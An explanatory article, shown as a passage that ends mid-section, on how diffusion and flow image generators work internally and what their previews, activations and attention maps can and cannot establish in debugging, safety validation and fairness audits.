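# What the internal workings of image generators can and cannot show in safety audits and debugging

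## What happens inside an image generator, and what can an auditor look at?

Diffusion models and flow models are neural networks that turn random noise into a picture, usually over a series of steps. They dominate text-to-image generation, in which a user types a description (the prompt) and receives an image. The two families have different origins, but *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that both learn essentially the same thing, a rule for moving noise gradually toward the distribution of real images. Both kinds of image generator produce a sequence of unfinished pictures before the final one.

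The simplest way to check an image generator is output testing, which means judging it only by its finished images. Anyone who can submit prompts can do this. People with access to the model can also save the unfinished states and the network activity that produced them. Whether those records are useful depends on what an auditor wants to establish, and knowing how the generator produces them makes that easier to judge.

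### From prompt to picture

A text encoder, a language network trained beforehand, converts a prompt such as "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door" into lists of numbers. In Stable Diffusion 3, an open model described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the text encoders stay frozen while the image network trains. Some newer systems add a stage before the encoder. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "Prompt Enhancer", a language model that expands a short request into a long and detailed one. When it is switched on, the image network may never receive the user's own sentence, so an auditor who logs only what the user typed could blame the network for a detail that the Prompt Enhancer added.

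The generator then draws a grid of random numbers, which a stored seed makes repeatable. On most systems this grid is a latent, a compressed numerical form of an image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) moved generation into this compressed space because training on pixels often took hundreds of GPU days. Qwen-Image-2.0 shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 16 and keeps 64 numbers at each remaining position, so a 1,024 by 1,024 image with about 3.1 million colour values becomes 262,144 numbers.

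The network then receives the current latent, the current noise level and the encoded prompt, and estimates what to remove. The sampler, the numerical procedure that sets the number and size of the steps, uses this estimate to move the latent a little way toward an image, then calls the network again. The full version of Qwen-Image-2.0 runs this loop 40 times. A faster version, which its developers trained to imitate the full one, needs 4 network calls. The sequence of latents from first to last is the trajectory. A four-step generator gives an auditor very few intermediate states to look at, and a one-step generator gives none between the noise and the result.

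Last, a decoder, which is a separate network with its own faults, turns the final latent into pixels. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that compression permanently discards fine detail, which tends to damage small text and smooth out texture. The paper surveys newer generators that work directly on pixels and have no decoder.

### The equations

Training explains what the network's estimates mean. Developers take a real image (or its latent) $x_0$, mix in random noise $\epsilon$, and train the network to recover what they mixed. In a diffusion model the mixture at noise level $t$ is

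$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 ,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number that falls from nearly 1 (almost all image) to nearly 0 (almost all noise) as $t$ grows. The usual target for the network is $\epsilon$. A flow model of the common "rectified" kind uses a straight line instead:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon , \qquad v = \epsilon - x_0 ,$$

with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The target $v$ is the velocity, the rate at which $x_t$ changes as $t$ increases, and on a straight line it is the same everywhere. There is a trap in the notation. Yan and colleagues warn that flow papers often write $x_0$ for the noise and $x_1$ for the image, with time running the other way, so anyone comparing recordings from two codebases should settle this first.

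Generation runs the process in reverse. For a flow model the plainest sampler takes the step that *SteerFlow* (2026) writes out:

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - v_\theta(x_t, t, c)\,\Delta t ,$$

where $v_\theta$ is the network's velocity estimate and $c$ the encoded prompt. Given the starting noise, nothing in this step is random. Other samplers inject fresh noise at every step, and then the starting noise alone does not fix the picture.

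At any point along the way, the network's estimate implies a guess at the finished image. This is the predicted clean image, and it comes from solving the mixing equations for $x_0$:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} \quad\text{(diffusion)}, \qquad \hat x_0 = x_t - t\,\hat v \quad\text{(flow)}.$$

Substituting the true velocity $\epsilon - x_0$ into the second formula cancels the noise terms and leaves $x_0$. A real network only estimates the velocity, so its guess at the clean image is only as good as that estimate. *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct* (2026) explains that even a perfect network would return an average over all the clean images compatible with the current state. The same paper gives the formulas that convert noise, velocity and clean-image predictions into one another. An auditor who has saved the latent, the noise level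 and any one of these predictions can calculate the other two, so agreement among the three should not be counted as three pieces of evidence.

### Guidance

Networks trained this way tend to follow the prompt too loosely for users' taste, and nearly all text-to-image systems correct for it with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training, developers blank out the prompt on a random share of examples, so that one network learns to predict both with a prompt and without. During generation the sampler calls it both ways and exaggerates the difference:

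$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big] .$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w=0$ the prompt has no effect, at $w=1$ the formula gives the ordinary prompted prediction, and above 1 the image follows the prompt more closely, typically with less variety between seeds. Ho and Salimans use a scale that is one less than this $w$, so a log entry of 6.5 in their convention means 7.5 here. Flow models apply the same formula to velocities.

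An auditor can record the bracketed difference, which measures how strongly the prompt influences the prediction at a given step. Some generators don't compute it. FLUX.1-dev, a widely used open model, was trained to imitate guided predictions directly. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection* (2026) explains that it makes one network call per step, where ordinary guidance makes two. *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* (2025) notes that the model has no explicit branch for the empty prompt. Any audit method that relies on the difference between predictions with and without the prompt must therefore be adapted to work on FLUX.1-dev.

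### What an auditor can record

The records that take the least extra computation to collect are the ones the sampler already handles: the latent after each step, the noise or velocity prediction, and the predicted clean image. Open-source tools make them easy to get. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the manual for a standard library of image generators, shows how to run custom code after every step to turn the latents into small preview pictures or stop the run early.

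The other records come from inside the network. An activation is the set of numbers that one layer computes while processing one state. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) indexes activations by block (a group of layers) and step. Its target model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, has 24 blocks and runs for 28 steps. By the sizing rule in Esser and colleagues, each block in a 24-block network outputs 1,536 numbers per image patch. For one picture with 1,024 patches, saving the output of every block at every step would produce about a billion numbers, or two gigabytes at ordinary precision. The latents from the same run come to under two million numbers.

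So researchers save only a selection. Yamamoto and colleagues keep three blocks at three steps. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) follows a single layer of an older model through the run, and only on the prompted half of the guidance calculation. This is sensible for research, but if a search of the saved layers finds no trace of a concept, the concept may still have been in a layer that nobody saved.

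Attention maps come from the layers that combine image and text. Each of these layers computes weights for how strongly each region of the image draws on each word of the prompt. A word's map shows its weights laid out over the image. Under the rule in Esser and colleagues, a 24-block network has 24 parallel attention units per block. Over 28 steps, that produces 16,128 maps for each word. A single heat map in a published figure is nearly always an average of maps that someone selected from this set.

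People can't interpret raw activations directly, so researchers use three main tools to study them. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property, such as whether the picture will contain a person, from activations or other internal signals. A sparse autoencoder is a model that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that single features match ideas people recognize. An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal quantity to see how the output changes. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit for such work, supports interventions on the text encoder, the main network, the latents and the decoder. It can scale a quantity, zero it, corrupt it or patch in values from another run. It also logs the model version, the seeds and the exact specification of each change, which others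 need to repeat the result.

All of this requires access to the model, which varies between auditors. *DNA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for tracing an image to the model that made it, distinguishes two levels of access. One auditor has only the encoder and decoder, while the other can also submit a latent, a noise level and a prompt to the main network and get its prediction back. The second auditor can run a sampler and collect whole trajectories, but still can't see activations or attention maps. Users of a closed commercial service usually get only finished images, so the provider would have to hand over records for an audit. According to *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), those records should contain trajectories, their prompts, guidance scales, seeds and sampler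 settings, and proof of which model produced them.

### Three uses, three claims

Debugging starts from a fault that somebody has already seen and must identify its cause, because the cause determines the repair. The Qwen team sorts failures by cause. If the model was trained on too few images of some kind, the team adds training data. If the model has the ability but misinterprets the request, they improve the prompt rewriter. If the problem is in the model's learned preferences, they adjust the reward used in later training.

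Suppose a user asks for a poster and the small lettering comes out garbled. The developer can read the saved rewritten prompt to see whether the first stage, the prompt rewriter, kept the wording. They can also pass a real poster through the encoder and decoder, with no generation in between, to test whether the decoder can reproduce letters of that size. If the rewritten prompt looks suspicious, the developer can run the same seed with the user's own words. If the lettering then comes out right, and does so again on a handful of other seeds, the developer has good reason to think the rewriter caused the problem.

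The developer then has a faithful explanation, one that describes what caused the output. Explanations that are merely plausible are much easier to find. A probe may find information in a layer that the rest of the network never uses, and a heat map may highlight the expected region for reasons unrelated to the error. Interventions are the usual way to tell the two kinds of explanation apart, because changing the supposed cause should change the output.

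Safety validation, unlike debugging, has to show that a failure is rare or absent across all the requests the generator will receive. If the harmless poster request had instead produced a gory picture, the same log would again show a phrase that the rewriter inserted. The developer could fix the rewriter and get a clean picture. That would be successful debugging but almost no evidence of safety, because it covers one prompt and a few seeds. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. At the conventional 95% level, one clean run is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs, and even then it holds only for prompts like the ones tested, whereas people trying to defeat a safeguard will use other prompts.

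More detail about a single run doesn't change this arithmetic. Internal records could also help with safety by feeding a detector that checks every run, but their value would depend on how often the detector is wrong. Its true positive rate is the share of real cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both. Neither rate means much unless you know how common real cases are. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images are unsafe, and a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. It catches 95 unsafe images, misses 5, and raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than one in fifty flagged images is unsafe. That might be acceptable to a developer looking for examples of a bug, but an operator who blocked every flagged image would annoy many customers and still let five unsafe images through.

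A fairness audit needs a measured difference between groups. Rahman and colleagues give a version precise enough to calculate with. Fix a neutral prompt such as "A portrait photo of a lawyer", generate $N$ images, and have a classifier score each one for, say, perceived masculine presentation. The fairness gap is the distance between the average score and a reference value chosen in advance, for instance one half. Since $N$ images give only an estimate, they put a margin of error around it:

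$$\varepsilon_N = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\alpha)}{2N}} ,$$

where $K$ is the number of guidance scales under test and $\alpha$ the accepted chance of error. The audit finds the criterion supported if the whole interval lies within the agreed tolerance, violated if the whole interval lies beyond it, and inconclusive otherwise.

With one guidance scale and $\alpha$ at 5%, a single image gives a margin of about 1.36 on a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Supporting a tolerance of 0.05 takes 738 images, even when the estimated gap is exactly zero. Saving every latent and activation from one portrait of a lawyer might help explain why that portrait shows a man, but it cannot establish that the generator draws too many men, because that claim is about a proportion across many images.

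## What does a half-finished image reveal?

An auditor can save the predicted clean image after every step to see how the picture develops. The first previews might show a brownish blur, later ones a street, and only the last ones signs on the shops. But the order in which these details appear doesn't establish when each was settled, because the way developers train the network can make a preview blurred even when the run's outcome is already certain.

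### The preview is an average

Many different pairs of image and noise mix to exactly the same state, so no single velocity estimate can be right for all of them. Developers penalize the squared error, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of the possible right answers. Rezvan, Gille and colleagues (2026), in *Causality–Δ*, write this out for flow models. In the notation used so far, with $t=1$ for pure noise and $t=0$ for the finished image, the ideal velocity is

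$$v^*(x_t,t)=\mathbb{E}[\,\epsilon-x_0\mid x_t\,],$$

the average over all pairs that could have produced $x_t$, weighted by their probability. The state itself equals $(1-t)\,\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]+t\,\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\mid x_t]$. Putting both into the formula for the predicted clean image cancels the noise terms:

$$\hat x_0=x_t-t\,v^*=\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t].$$

An ideal preview is a blend of every finished image compatible with the current state, and it need not resemble any of them. If the state fits a red car and a blue car equally well, the preview shows a purplish car, even if the generator never outputs purple cars. An auditor who spots something odd in an early preview may be looking at a mixture of several ordinary images.

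An image with a single pixel makes this concrete. Let the finished pixel be white ($+1$) or black ($-1$) with equal chance, and let $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$ with ordinary Gaussian noise. By Bayes' rule, the odds of white against black are $\exp\!\big(2(1-t)x_t/t^2\big)$ to one, and the average of the two values is therefore

$$\hat x_0=\tanh\!\left(\frac{(1-t)\,x_t}{t^2}\right).$$

Suppose the noisy pixel reads 0.5. At $t=0.9$ the preview is about 0.06, almost exactly mid-grey. The same reading gives 0.76 at $t=0.5$ and practically 1 at $t=0.2$, because a black pixel is less likely to produce a reading of 0.5 when there is less noise. No finished pixel is ever grey, so the grey preview reflects uncertainty about whether the pixel is black or white, rather than a draft of its final colour.

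### When does the outcome become fixed?

Someone who knows only the current state and the distribution of images would be uncertain how the run will end. Whether it could actually still end either way depends on the sampler.

With a deterministic sampler and very small steps, a pixel's next value depends only on its current value and the noise level, so two paths can never cross (if they met, they would be the same path from then on). A pixel that starts at exactly zero stays there by symmetry. A pixel that starts above zero can't cross that path, so it ends white, and one that starts below ends black. The sign of the starting noise therefore fixes the outcome before the first step, but the preview doesn't show this at the start. For a pixel that starts at 0.5, the preview is exactly 0 at the beginning, 0.06 at $t=0.9$ and 0.66 at $t=0.5$.

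Some samplers add fresh noise at every step, in the amount that reverses the original noising. With such a sampler, the pixel ends white in 53% of runs from a reading of 0.5 at $t=0.9$, and in 88% from the same reading at $t=0.5$. The preview gives the correct odds for this sampler, and the outcome is still undecided while the preview is grey. When the outcome is decided therefore depends on the sampler.

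Nothing about this is special to one pixel, nor does it take two networks. Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, set out a whole family of samplers for one trained model. With $\tau$ running from noise to image, each member follows

$$dX=\big[\,b(X,\tau)+\kappa\,s(X,\tau)\,\big]\,d\tau+\sqrt{2\kappa}\;dW .$$

Here $b$ is the velocity towards the image, $dW$ is fresh random noise, and $\kappa\ge 0$ is the noise strength, which the user picks. The score $s$ is the direction in which noisy states become more common. For an ordinary flow model it is just $-\hat\epsilon/t$, so the network already supplies it. Setting $\kappa=0$ gives the deterministic sampler. For any other value, the noise spreads the states out and the extra term exactly offsets this by pulling them back towards crowded regions. So over many runs, the states at any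 noise level have the same distribution whatever $\kappa$ is, although the individual paths differ.

A log that doesn't record the sampler is therefore hard to interpret. Two auditors could use the same weights, prompt and starting noise with different samplers and get different trajectories without either making a mistake. The distributions are also guaranteed to match only if the network is perfect and the steps are infinitely small. In practice, the finished images can differ too, including in how often they show particular groups of people.

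Some experiments make sense for only one kind of sampler. *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap* (2026) measures commitment time by holding two runs together up to some step, releasing them, and comparing the finished pictures. It uses a random sampler, which adds fresh noise that pushes the runs apart after their release. With a deterministic sampler, the same test would measure only how fast the small differences already between the runs grow.

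In a real network, the starting noise can fix much of the final image. Briq, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *The Amazing Stability of Flow Matching*, trained flow models on photographs of celebrities' faces and ran them deterministically. Two models trained on disjoint halves of the data produced nearly the same face from the same noise. A face-recognition network gave such pairs an average similarity of 0.69, against 0.34 for unrelated pairs. Shrinking the model from 675 million to 33 million parameters left the similarity at 0.81, and switching to a different architecture lowered it to 0.55. These models take no prompt and generate only faces, but the result suggests that "the starting noise led to this face" is often a better description of a deterministic run than any account of a decision at a particular step, such as step 12.

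### Why large features settle early

In the single-pixel example, the preview is still vague halfway through the run, but previews from large generators usually show the layout long before that.

In an image whose 10,000 pixels are either all white or all black, each pixel is close to pure noise at $t=0.9$, but averaging them shrinks the noise a hundredfold and makes the colour obvious. *Some remarks on the connection between generative diffusion and optimal transport* (2026) gives a formula for when a cloud of noisy states splits into separate clusters, which physicists call speciation. The split happens when the signal-to-noise ratio, $(1-t)/t$, passes a threshold that falls as one over the square root of the number of dimensions. The threshold is 1 for one pixel, so the split comes at $t=0.5$, but it is 0.01 for 10,000 pixels in agreement, so the split comes at $t\approx0.99$, when the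 image is still almost pure noise. A feature that involves most of the picture, such as whether it is day or night, affects thousands of values and can emerge almost immediately, while a small detail such as an earring can't.

Measurements on recent models fit this. *CAST* (2026) decodes the predicted clean image at every step and scores its match to the prompt with CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text. The score climbs steeply, then levels off 11% of the way through the run for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% for FLUX.2-dev. By then the previews show the main layout. A single score for the whole prompt can level off while a hand still has six fingers, so an auditor can use the plateau to see when the gist appeared but can learn little from it about details.

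The network can have information about the layout even when the preview is illegible. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) predicted the layout from activations at the first step, when the preview showed nothing coherent.

### Switching the prompt midway

Researchers can also interfere with a run and see what changes, rather than only watch previews. Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025) do this in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*. They start a run with a plain prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", replace it at a chosen step with "a realistic photo of an old person", and let the run finish. A vision-language model then classifies the person in the finished image as old or not. They repeat this for 100 seeds and for every possible switching step. The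 share of images classified as old is the concept insertion success.

They tested five models (Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1-dev) on about 800 combinations of concept and setting. To summarize each curve they report crossing times, the latest points at which a switch still succeeds in 50% or 70% of runs. The scale runs from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image, so a smaller number means that the concept can enter later. For accessories such as glasses, the averages were:

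| Model | Latest switch for 50% success | Latest switch for 70% success |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| SDXL | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

On SDXL, a user could wait for about 24 of the 40 steps and still have an even chance of adding the glasses. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the chance of adding a physical trait fell to 50% at time 0.69, or roughly 16 steps into the 50-step run. Across the five models, style, weather, season and time of day had to be added early, while age and gender could be added as late as the middle of the run. The chance of adding a concept generally fell sooner and more abruptly in the flow models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, than in the diffusion models.

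A prompt also had to introduce a concept earlier if the concept was unusual for the setting. For example, a prompt could introduce a baby later at a playground than at a bus stop, and hospital scrubs later in a hospital than on a street. A table of crossing times for "baby" or "scrubs" would therefore mislead anyone who applied it to a new scene.

The measurements seem solid. Four different vision-language models produced closely matching curves for animals, and rewording the base prompt shifted the curves a little without changing their shape. The curve shows how late one particular intervention, switching to a new prompt, still works. This is narrower than the word "locked", which Görgün and colleagues use, might suggest, because the curve doesn't show when the original run became certain to produce a young person. Under a deterministic sampler, the starting noise and the plain prompt had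 already fixed that outcome, and the new prompt succeeds by changing the velocities after the switch. A stronger intervention, such as a higher guidance scale, might well work later, but the experiments kept each Stable Diffusion model at its default setting.

Two details support this narrower reading. Görgün and colleagues also ran the test backwards, starting with the concept in the prompt and then removing it. Removal stopped working considerably earlier than insertion. If each concept became fixed at a single moment, both should stop working at roughly the same point. They also discarded seeds whose plain-prompt image already contained the concept, and when too few seeds remained, they used a negative prompt to suppress it. This is sensible for measuring insertion, but the curves therefore leave out runs in which the concept appeared without being requested, which are the runs a developer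 needs when debugging an unwanted object.

The switch also changes the rest of the picture. On a separate set of 1,760 edited images, the similarity between original and edited versions fell from 0.93 to 0.77 as the switch moved from the 30% point of the curve to the 90% point. An early switch that removes a fault may do so by producing a substantially different image.

### Critical windows

Features of the final image seem to settle during short stretches of the run, called critical windows, and several groups have tried to explain why. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) gave the first rigorous explanation for a broad class of data.

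Their test adds noise to a finished image up to some level, runs the generator again from there, and checks whether a feature survived. If a brown cat comes back as a grey cat, that amount of noise erased the colour but kept the species. Earlier experiments mostly saved a midpoint of the original run and restarted from it, which gives nothing useful under a deterministic sampler, since every restart returns the same picture. Adding new noise avoids this problem. For the white pixel, noise up to $t=0.9$ followed by a deterministic run returns white 54% of the time, and noise up to $t=0.5$ returns it 84% of the time. This test shows a gradual transition because it measures how much noise it takes to erase a feature. Restarting the same sampler from a midpoint shows an outcome fixed from the start, because it tests whether that particular run could have ended differently.

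The theory treats images as a mixture of groups and predicts when noise makes two groups indistinguishable. In Li and Chen's version of the noising process, the distance between groups shrinks by a factor $e^{-T}$ after time $T$, while the noise settles at size 1, so two groups with centres a distance $D$ apart blur together at around $T=\ln D$. Their demonstration has four groups on a line, at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. For a point in the second group, the nearest other group is 200 away and $\ln 200\approx5.3$, so adding noise for less time than that (up to a margin) and then regenerating returns the same group. The right-hand pair is at least 29,800 away and $\ln 29{,}800\approx10.3$. Between the two times, regeneration returns either member of the left-hand pair, and after the second it returns any of the four. Generation runs through these stages in reverse, so left separates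 from right before the members of each pair separate. According to the theory, this is why broad categories appear before details.

The proof needs strong assumptions. Each group must be built from single-peaked pieces with thin tails, the network must be perfect, and the sampler must run in continuous time. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, dropped the condition on the shape of the groups. Write $\varepsilon$ for a small tolerance and measure differences by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose that after noising for time $T$, brown cats differ from cats in general by at most $\varepsilon$, while cats differ from everything else by at least $1-\varepsilon^2$. Regenerating from noised brown cats then gives a distribution whose distance from ordinary cats is at most

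$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\max(1,W)}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $W$ is the number of non-cats per cat.

That result is very general, but its guarantee weakens as $W$ grows, and $W is large for the rare content that a safety audit is usually looking for. If cats make up one image in a hundred, $W$ is 99 and the bound is about $71\varepsilon$. Since total variation distance never exceeds 1, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.014.

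The window may also be wider than "narrow" suggests. For two round Gaussian groups, Li and colleagues find a window whose width doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, but at $\varepsilon=0.1$ their formulas give a width of about 4.4 time units, over which the signal fades nearly 80-fold. These formulas are only bounds, so the true transition may be sharper. The theorem can also fail to give any window, because no noise level is guaranteed to meet both of its conditions. It covers only samplers that draw each new state at random from its correct distribution, not the deterministic samplers common with flow models.

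The most serious gap for image auditing, which Li and Chen acknowledge, is that their theorem requires well-separated groups, while colour, height and orientation vary continuously. An orange car should need less added noise to turn red than to turn purple, but the theory cannot describe this difference. They think most features of natural data are continuous.

On a real generator they did find fairly abrupt changes. They noised and regenerated 250 Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures of cars, using a 500-step run, and used CLIP to label the results. Agreement with the original background fell by 25% between noise steps 480 and 490. Colour agreement fell less sharply, between steps 450 and 470. With 200 portraits of laboratory technicians and a 100-step run, agreement on perceived gender dropped from over 80% to about 50% between steps 80 and 84. That is much closer to pure noise than the mid-run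 timing Görgün and colleagues report for gender in their prompt-switching tests, which included the same model. The prompts differed, so the comparison is loose, but the results are compatible. Adding enough noise can erase the original gender without a new prompt, and a new prompt can still override gender much later in generation.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared several tests on the same network in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*. One of their models was DiT-XL, which takes a class label such as "golden retriever" instead of a prompt. They first measured the gap between its predictions with and without the label, which guidance amplifies, and found that it was widest near $t=0.2$. They then added noise to finished images and regenerated them without the label, and the class began to flip at around $t=0.5$. In a third test,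 they supplied the label only during an interval lasting a tenth of the run, and a classifier made the fewest errors when that interval began near $t=0.4$.

The gap is a real internal signal, but it peaks when the label changes the prediction most, and by then the change makes little difference to the class. An auditor who logged only the gap would therefore have put the important moment far too late in the run. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DiT-XL devotes computation to the label after the class no longer depends on it.

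Their second model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, gave consistent answers, with every transition close to $t=1$. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may generally have earlier windows, but leave this for others to test. Two models are weak evidence for it, and they are hard to compare because DiT-XL is a diffusion model and Stable Diffusion 3 is a flow model, so the same $t$ stands for different amounts of noise. Zhang and colleagues also found that the pixel-by-pixel difference from the original image rose smoothly through the point at which the class flipped, so automated monitoring of pixel differences would have missed the flip.

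*Enhancing Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformer via Split-Text Conditioning* (2025) describes meaning as emerging gradually rather than in sharp windows, "lacking clear natural boundaries", although objects generally come before relations and relations before attributes. The accessory figures above look gradual too, with the 50% and 70% marks about a tenth of the run apart. But those curves average over many seeds, and they would slope gently even if each image changed suddenly at a slightly different step. Explaining one faulty picture therefore requires testing that picture's own seed.

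### Bent paths and few-step generators

Flow models are trained on straight paths, each from one noise sample to one image. But developers normally pair noise and images at random, so the paths cross, and where they cross the network learns the average direction. As a result, the path that the sampler follows bends. This makes half-finished images much harder to read than they would be on a straight path, where the direction at any point would lead directly to the final picture.

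In the single-pixel example, the preview at $t=1$ is 0 for every starting value, so every path first moves towards mid-grey. A pixel that starts at 0.5 falls to about 0.37 near $t=0.6$, then rises to 1. If the sampler took the whole distance in one straight step, it would produce a grey pixel, which is not a valid image. This is why developers can't simply cut an ordinary model down to one step.

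One remedy is reflow, which Mirafzali and Marinescu describe. Developers run the trained model, pair each starting noise with the image it produced, and train again on those pairs. Repeated rounds make the paths straighter. For the pixel, every positive start is now paired with white, so the lines no longer cross and the ideal preview is pure white from the first moment, instead of a slowly brightening grey. The noise still leads to the same final pixel as before. How early a preview becomes clear therefore depends partly on how developers paired noise with images, so a difference between two generators' previews can reflect their training more than when their outcomes became fixed.

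Other methods train a network to take long jumps. A consistency model learns to go from any point on a path straight to its end. MeanFlow learns the average velocity over a stretch of the path, so one subtraction covers that stretch. Ideally, both return the endpoint of the path, whereas an ordinary network returns the average image. From a start of 0.5, the ordinary network's preview is 0 and an ideal consistency model's output is 1. Software that labels both outputs "predicted clean image" shows two different quantities, and only the ordinary network's preview gives any information about how many finished images still fit the state.

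Few-step generators produce few half-finished images to save. If a four-step generator behaves at all like the full-length models in *CAST*, the layout forms within the first step, before any image can be saved. Prompt switching still works, but only at three points instead of forty or fifty, which is too few to locate a window.

Running the slower model from which a fast one was distilled, such as the 40-step Qwen-Image-2.0 for the 4-step version, can help explain the fast model's picture only to the extent that the two models match. Some distillation methods train the fast model to reach the same endpoint as the slow one from the same noise, which makes the slow model's path at least a relevant comparison. Others, such as distribution matching distillation, only require the two models' images to be similar as a group. The same noise may then give different pictures, so the auditor should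 first check whether the pictures match. Even if they match perfectly, the fast model may have reached its picture in a different way.

A one-step generator has no intermediate steps to inspect, but it does have intermediate layers. Mirafzali and Marinescu passed the intermediate layers of one-step models through each model's own output stage. In some models, the decoded pictures grew cleaner from layer to layer, much as previews do from step to step in a slower sampler. A MeanFlow model tested on short jumps first removed noise and then put some back, while drifting models, another family, showed no such progression. An auditor can therefore use layers in place of the missing steps in some generators, but has to check that this works for each one.

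## Do attention maps show which words produced which parts of the image?

Previews can show when part of a picture appeared, but not which words caused it. Attention maps contain real information about the picture, but they don't show this by themselves either. If a generator puts a yellow stripe across a kitchen floor, a developer who opens the map for "yellow" may see the stripe light up even if the word didn't cause it.

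### How a map is made

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an attention layer, the network computes a query from each image patch, and a key and a value from each token. The better a patch's query matches a token's key, the more weight the patch gives that token:

$$A_{p,w}=\frac{\exp(q_p\cdot k_w/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{j}\exp(q_p\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)},\qquad o_p=\sum_w A_{p,w}\,v_w .$$

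Here $q_p$ is the query of patch $p$, $k_w$ and $v_w$ are the key and value of token $w$, and $d$ is the dimension of a query. The patch receives $o_p$, a weighted sum of the tokens' values. The map for "yellow" shows the weights $A_{p,\text{yellow}}$ but not the value, so a token can have a large weight at a patch and still contribute nothing that later layers use.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, proposed a way to combine the thousands of maps from a single run, which many later studies use as a baseline. DAAM stands for diffusion attentive attribution maps. Working with Stable Diffusion 2.0, they enlarged every map to the size of the image and added them up:

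$$D_w(p)=\sum_{\text{steps}}\;\sum_{\text{layers}}\;\sum_{\text{heads}}\tilde A_{p,w} ,$$

where $\tilde A$ is an enlarged map and heads are the parallel attention units within a layer. To get a yes-or-no mask, they kept the pixels where $D_w$ reached at least a fraction $\tau$ of its own maximum. This means that every word gets a highlighted region, however little attention it received. With $\tau=0.4$, a map that peaks at 50 lights up wherever it exceeds 20, and a map that peaks at 0.5 lights up wherever it exceeds 0.2.

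To test the masks, Tang and colleagues generated 100 images from ordinary photo captions and 100 from captions with the nouns swapped at random. Annotators outlined the objects by hand. The researchers scored the masks by intersection over union, which is the area where mask and outline overlap as a percentage of the total area they cover. On 80 common kinds of object, DAAM averaged 64.8 for the ordinary captions and 60.8 for those with swapped nouns. Highlighting the whole image scored about 20, and networks trained to outline objects scored between 75 and 84.

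That is impressive for a method with no such training. But annotators could outline only the objects that had appeared, so the test left out every word that failed to produce anything, and developers will often be asking about those words. For other parts of speech, Tang and colleagues asked people to rate the maps. The ratings were close to "good" for verbs and adjectives and nearer to "fair" for numerals and adverbs. Tang and colleagues said this second test was meant to show plausibility. They had also considered changing the prompt and seeing how the image changed, but in pilot experiments even minor changes to the prompt gave significantly different images, so they relied on attention instead.

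### Maps in newer generators

Stable Diffusion 2.0 feeds text information into the image through separate cross-attention layers. Newer generators such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 use a transformer that puts text tokens and image patches in one sequence and updates both at every layer. By the middle of the network, the token for "dragon" has absorbed information from the picture and from the other words, so its attention map no longer reflects that word alone. An auditor also can't get a map for "sky" unless the prompt mentions sky, and adding the word would change the picture.

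Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, solved the second problem by adding extra tokens that can read the image but not affect it. The user lists some concepts, and the text encoder turns each into a token. At every layer these concept tokens gather information from the image patches and from one another, using the weights that the network normally applies to the prompt. The image patches and prompt tokens ignore them. Helbling and colleagues then compare the outputs of the attention layer, where older methods compared queries with keys:

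$$\phi_{p,c}=\frac{\exp(o_p\cdot o_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(o_p\cdot o_{c'})} ,$$

where $o_p$ is the output for patch $p$ and $o_c$ the output for concept $c$. The final map averages this over several layers.

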